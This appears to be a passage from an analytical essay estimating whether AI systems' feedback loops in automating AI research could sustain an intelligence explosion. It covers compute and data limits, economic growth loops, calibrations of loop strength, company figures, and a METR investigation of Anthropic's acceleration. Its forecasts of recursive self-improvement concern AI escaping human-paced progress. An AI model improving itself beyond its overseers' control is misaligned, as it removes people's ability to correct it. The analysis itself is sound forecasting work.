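Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation. But they replaced the number of researchers in that equation with the compute used for experiments. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

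growth rate of the horizon = e(1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better algorithms that more experiments bring. If e and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether e is constant. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. They estimated e at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The relationship held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range of compute, though the gains seemed to shrink somewhat for the largest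 models.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If past compute growth continued, AI systems would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with 50 percent reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, they reach that milestone in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown delays it by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the shrinking gains for large models are real, the delays are much longer, and the ability to do tasks that take a person a week would come seven years late instead of two.

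These dates are already somewhat outdated. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours, so at most about 3.4 doublings remain. At one doubling every seven months, AI systems would reach the one-month milestone in about two years, around when the slowdown was supposed to start. That would remove most of the four-year delay for this milestone, though not for longer tasks. This correction is rough because METR's measurements are unreliable for tasks this long.

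The model also can't show that a self-improvement loop would stall without more compute, because it assumes this. Progress in the model depends only on experiments, not on human or automated researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces growth in the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They didn't add automated researchers, whose number would grow with the technology.

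### Which data can still grow

Unlike chips or power, training data can be copied for nothing, but companies may be unable to get more of the right kind. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its data, the amount of data should rise with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the data should double every year and grow 32-fold in five years. The amount people write grows far more slowly than that, and companies have already collected most of the good text on the public web. Public text written by people is therefore the kind of data closest to running out.

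Companies can buy other human data by licensing private archives or paying specialists to write examples and mark a model's answers. But the specialists' work gets expensive as the tasks get longer. At $100 an hour, a demonstration of a one-hour task costs $100, while one of a month-long task costs about $17,000, and ten thousand of those cost about $170 million. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, so does the price of each demonstration at the edge of its abilities.

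AI systems can produce their own training data for tasks where a computer can check the answers. A model attempts thousands of programming or mathematics problems, an automatic test marks the attempts, and the developers train the next model on the successful ones. This process mainly requires computation, so the supply of data for these skills depends mostly on the available compute. A self-improving system could keep generating harder problems for a long time if the test stays reliable.

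Training data is hardest to supply for skills that have no automatic test, such as choosing a research project. It may take six months to find out whether a choice was good, the result depends partly on luck, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. A model can generate a million research proposals in a day, but without a reliable way to pick out the good ones, training on them would mostly reinforce its existing habits. Developers can use expert judgments or another model's ratings, but experts are slow and models miss many of the same problems. Developers can also learn from the results when customers use AI systems for real work, but this new information arrives only as fast as the work gets done.

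Cunningham and colleagues accept that a lack of high-quality data could hold capabilities back. They also mention a counterargument from Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic progress makes each piece of data more useful. A method that learns as much from one page as an older method learned from two has the same effect as doubling the supply of pages. This is a good reason to doubt that running out of public text will stop progress. The argument applies less to research judgment, because even a better method can't learn from records that nobody has kept.

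### Whether capability can pay for its own inputs

All these shortages would ease if AI earned enough, because companies spend the revenue on chips, power and data. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. On this view, the spending limit in the table above is too pessimistic, because it is based on the assumption that world output keeps growing at its usual pace however capable AI becomes.

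Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic version of this argument to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the three economists restated Good's argument as an equation in which a machine's capability determines how fast it improves. Their equation behaves like the growth law dA/dt = kA^p. Aghion and his co-authors also warned that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve, so automating most of an economy would not necessarily cause explosive growth.

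Davidson and colleagues replaced the single equation with several linked loops. AI can improve software, so that each chip does the work of more people. It can improve chip designs, so that each dollar buys more computation. It can also raise economic output, part of which funds more chips and research. Each loop feeds the others; for example, better chips also run the AI systems that improve software.

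A simplified version shows how loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough together. Suppose AI can do a share f of the tasks in every part of the economy, while the number of human workers stays fixed. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent. In the long run, software then improves by f times its returns to research, and chips by f times theirs. Output also rises by about f percent once other investment has caught up, and so does spending on chips. All three effects increase the number of AI workers again, so growth accelerates if

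f × (r for software + r for chips + 1) > 1

This example assumes an r of 1 for software and, based roughly on the history of Moore's law, 5 for chips. If AI does 15 percent of tasks, software contributes 0.15, chips 0.75 and output 0.15. Each is below 1, so no loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because they sum to 1.05. The sum reaches 1 when AI does one-seventh of tasks, or about 14 percent. Davidson and colleagues, whose model also lets AI raise productivity in the rest of the economy, put the threshold at 13 percent.

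Growth would speed up well before the sum reached the threshold of 1. In the simplified version, growth from outside sources, such as a rising population, is divided by 1 minus the sum, so a sum of 0.5 doubles it and a sum of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The low threshold depends heavily on the estimate that r for chips is 5. If r were 1, AI would have to do a third of all tasks. The estimate relies on the same simple division that overstated r threefold for Stockfish, and it covers a period when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, which has since become much harder.

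The 13 percent figure also assumes that other inputs can always partly replace human work, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't apply if tasks that only people can do hold back everything else.

This kind of acceleration also differs from acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Self-improvement could stall in the laboratory and still contribute to explosive growth in the wider economy. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

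### How long each loop takes

The wider loops are slower because they involve physical construction.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Change the software around a model | seconds to weeks |
| Train a new model | months |
| Install chips that have been delivered | weeks to three months |
| Build a very large data centre | up to two years |
| Build a chip factory and bring it into full production | several years |

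The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also found from satellite images and permits that the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. AI might shorten these times, but concrete still has to set, and a factory has to make test chips before it can sell any. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops beyond algorithms might need five to 20 years to take full effect, compared with a few months for algorithms.

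The delay matters most when the loops are only slightly above the threshold. If one pass through the economic loop takes three years and each gain leads to another 10 percent larger, the gains take about 22 years to double. They would double in three years if each gain led to another twice as large. Davidson and colleagues note that in a model just above the threshold, output might take many decades to explode. The six years in their simulation would leave time for perhaps two rounds of building chip factories.

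Software can improve many times while a chip factory is under construction. A self-improvement loop that eventually stalls on existing chips could run out of easy improvements long before the factory opens.

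## How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the fastest loop, the one inside an AI company. They needed a more general condition than r > 1, which assumes that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of researchers. When AI systems are mostly assistants, better algorithms must first make the models more capable, and that added capability must then contribute to the research.

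Cunningham and colleagues give each of these links an elasticity. Call the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability the capability response, and the effect of capability on total research effort the research response. The loop can sustain an acceleration if

r × research response × capability response > 1

The derivation is the same as for full automation, except that the loop through AI now has an elasticity of λ times the two responses instead of λ alone. That product must exceed β, and dividing both sides by β gives the condition. The left side of the condition is a convenient measure of the loop's strength. With full automation, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

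### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (staff and chips) have both roughly tripled every year. They take the capability response from Epoch AI's data, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. This is an elasticity of 6.5 in their units.

Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient, which adds 15 points. With r at 1, achieving the next tenfold gain in the same time takes ten times the research effort. The loop therefore sustains its pace only if those 15 points raise research effort tenfold, or about 15 percent per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

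Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised research productivity by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, so the loop's strength is about 0.56. To reach the threshold, 16 points would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

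The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | r | Rise in research effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the calibration | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year, not threefold | 0.5 | 9% | 0.28 |
| Engineers work twice as fast, not four times | 1 | 4% | 0.28 |
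| Labour is only a third of research effort | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Tenfold algorithms, and labour only a third | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |

The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate from 2024. Ho's later guess of tenfold would put the loop above the threshold if nothing else changed. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing one growth rate by another is also risky, since it overstated r threefold for the chess program Stockfish.

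The capability response is the best measured of the three terms, but the estimate assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. If algorithmic gains have mostly helped large training runs, the response would be smaller for a company limited to its existing chips.

The research response is the weakest term, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used to count the 16 points. Even if engineers worked four times as fast, research would speed up by less, because it also needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which is why the figure in the table is 3 percent.

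The 9 percent figure could also understate the current response, because it is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent response would be about 17 percent a point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

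They also suggest estimating the research response without asking engineers how productive they feel. Older studies imply that making a model one point better is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of it. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the research response. For the response to reach 15 percent, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share. At OpenAI, coding models must have used less than 1 percent of research compute at the start of 2026, since a larger share could not have grown 100-fold.

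In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose". It seems too loose to show whether the loop is above or below the threshold. I put more weight on the low rows than on the one above 1, because the labour correction applies regardless of the other numbers.

### What the companies report

AI companies publish their own figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and none directly measures how research progress responds to AI's contribution.

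Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The amount of code Claude writes can be a poor guide to its contribution to research. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus argues that the company had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control.

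Anthropic's second measure is closer to research. It is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise at a high level. The share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If the work Claude led had taken no human time, the staff could have done about 35 percent more work. Any larger speed-up must come mostly from the tasks on which Claude assists.

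OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set its direction and priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

OpenAI's 100-fold growth in coding inference is a different kind of evidence, because it measures what the company gives up to use AI in research. Chips that are running coding models can't run experiments, so OpenAI presumably thinks the models' help is worth more than the experiments it gives up. Part of any recent speed-up may come from moving a larger share of chips to AI labour, which can't continue indefinitely because that share can't exceed 100 percent.

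### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had set a threshold: the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, and that it invited METR to examine the claim.

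METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

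Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives them as at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimates therefore don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks. With only the public models, thezvi concedes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same.

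METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Claude was still mainly an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

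Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

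METR is not wholly independent of the companies it studies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, METR's conclusion was less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own public August report, which METR said "overall understates" the acceleration.

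The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Epoch's public index, which covers the best models from all companies, shows no similar speed-up after October 2025. The speed-up may be limited to Anthropic, or to models the public has not yet seen.

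METR also collected informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would put the research response above the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

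### What a doubled pace implies

A company can double its pace while its feedback loop is well below the threshold. Suppose growth in staff and chips would raise capability by 10 points a year without help from AI, and the loop's strength is 0.5. The first 10 points lead to another 5, those lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. As with the wider economic loops, the long-run pace is the outside contribution divided by 1 minus the loop's strength.

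By this reasoning, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the strength is about 0.4. This is fairly close to the calibration's estimate of 0.56, which uses different evidence. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the rough agreement may be partly luck.

The calculation also assumes that the loop has reached a steady state and that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. A one-time jump in research effort could temporarily double the pace even if the loop were much weaker. If the latest models have not yet had their full effect on research, the loop could be stronger than 0.4.

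METR's finding is good evidence that the feedback matters, but it doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and chips were growing throughout. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic could have crossed that threshold even if the loop were only half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

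### A higher level or a rising rate

Two months before METR's report, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, near the table row where labour is a third of research effort. He expected very fast progress and, eventually, autonomous self-improvement, but doubted it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

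Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than the average for the period. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate at three hours. Naam takes this to mean that AI had become much more useful without visibly taking over research any faster. He adds that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research shows no tasks that Claude completed fully autonomously.

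Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as measures of research ability, though he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. It is less useful for measuring the loop's present strength, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still speed up research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and found that the AI worked mainly as this kind of assistant. METR's report also weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of faster progress, at least at Anthropic.

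Chan and colleagues are more worried. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration supports the claim that the threshold has not been reached better than the claim that newer systems are approaching it. A rising research response brings the threshold closer, but nobody has measured how fast it is rising.

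Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. They average historical estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

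The weak point in Chan and colleagues' estimate is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Output should less than double, because some effort is duplicated. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half. The estimate also leaves out shortages of compute and data, and the uncertainty ranges for two of the three fields include values of r below 1.

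People still disagreed about diminishing returns after METR's report. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress had become more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. His comparison is weakest for research that computers can't check.

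Naam would expect different data over the next year or two than Chan and colleagues would. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate if the loop's strength stays near 0.5, or speed up to about five times the old rate if it climbs to 0.8, which is still below the threshold. The single bend in October 2025 is compatible with either outcome.

### Forecasts

In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8 percent. Those figures now look low. If the ECI rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's finding means that growth rate doubled at one company after only a year.

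In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That would be full automation, but progress could still slow afterwards if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extend the faster trend since 2024, in which METR's time horizon doubles about every three months, but Naam's comparison suggests that real research may lag far behind that trend. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target rather than an independent forecast.

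thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR itself saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it was not confident in that conclusion.
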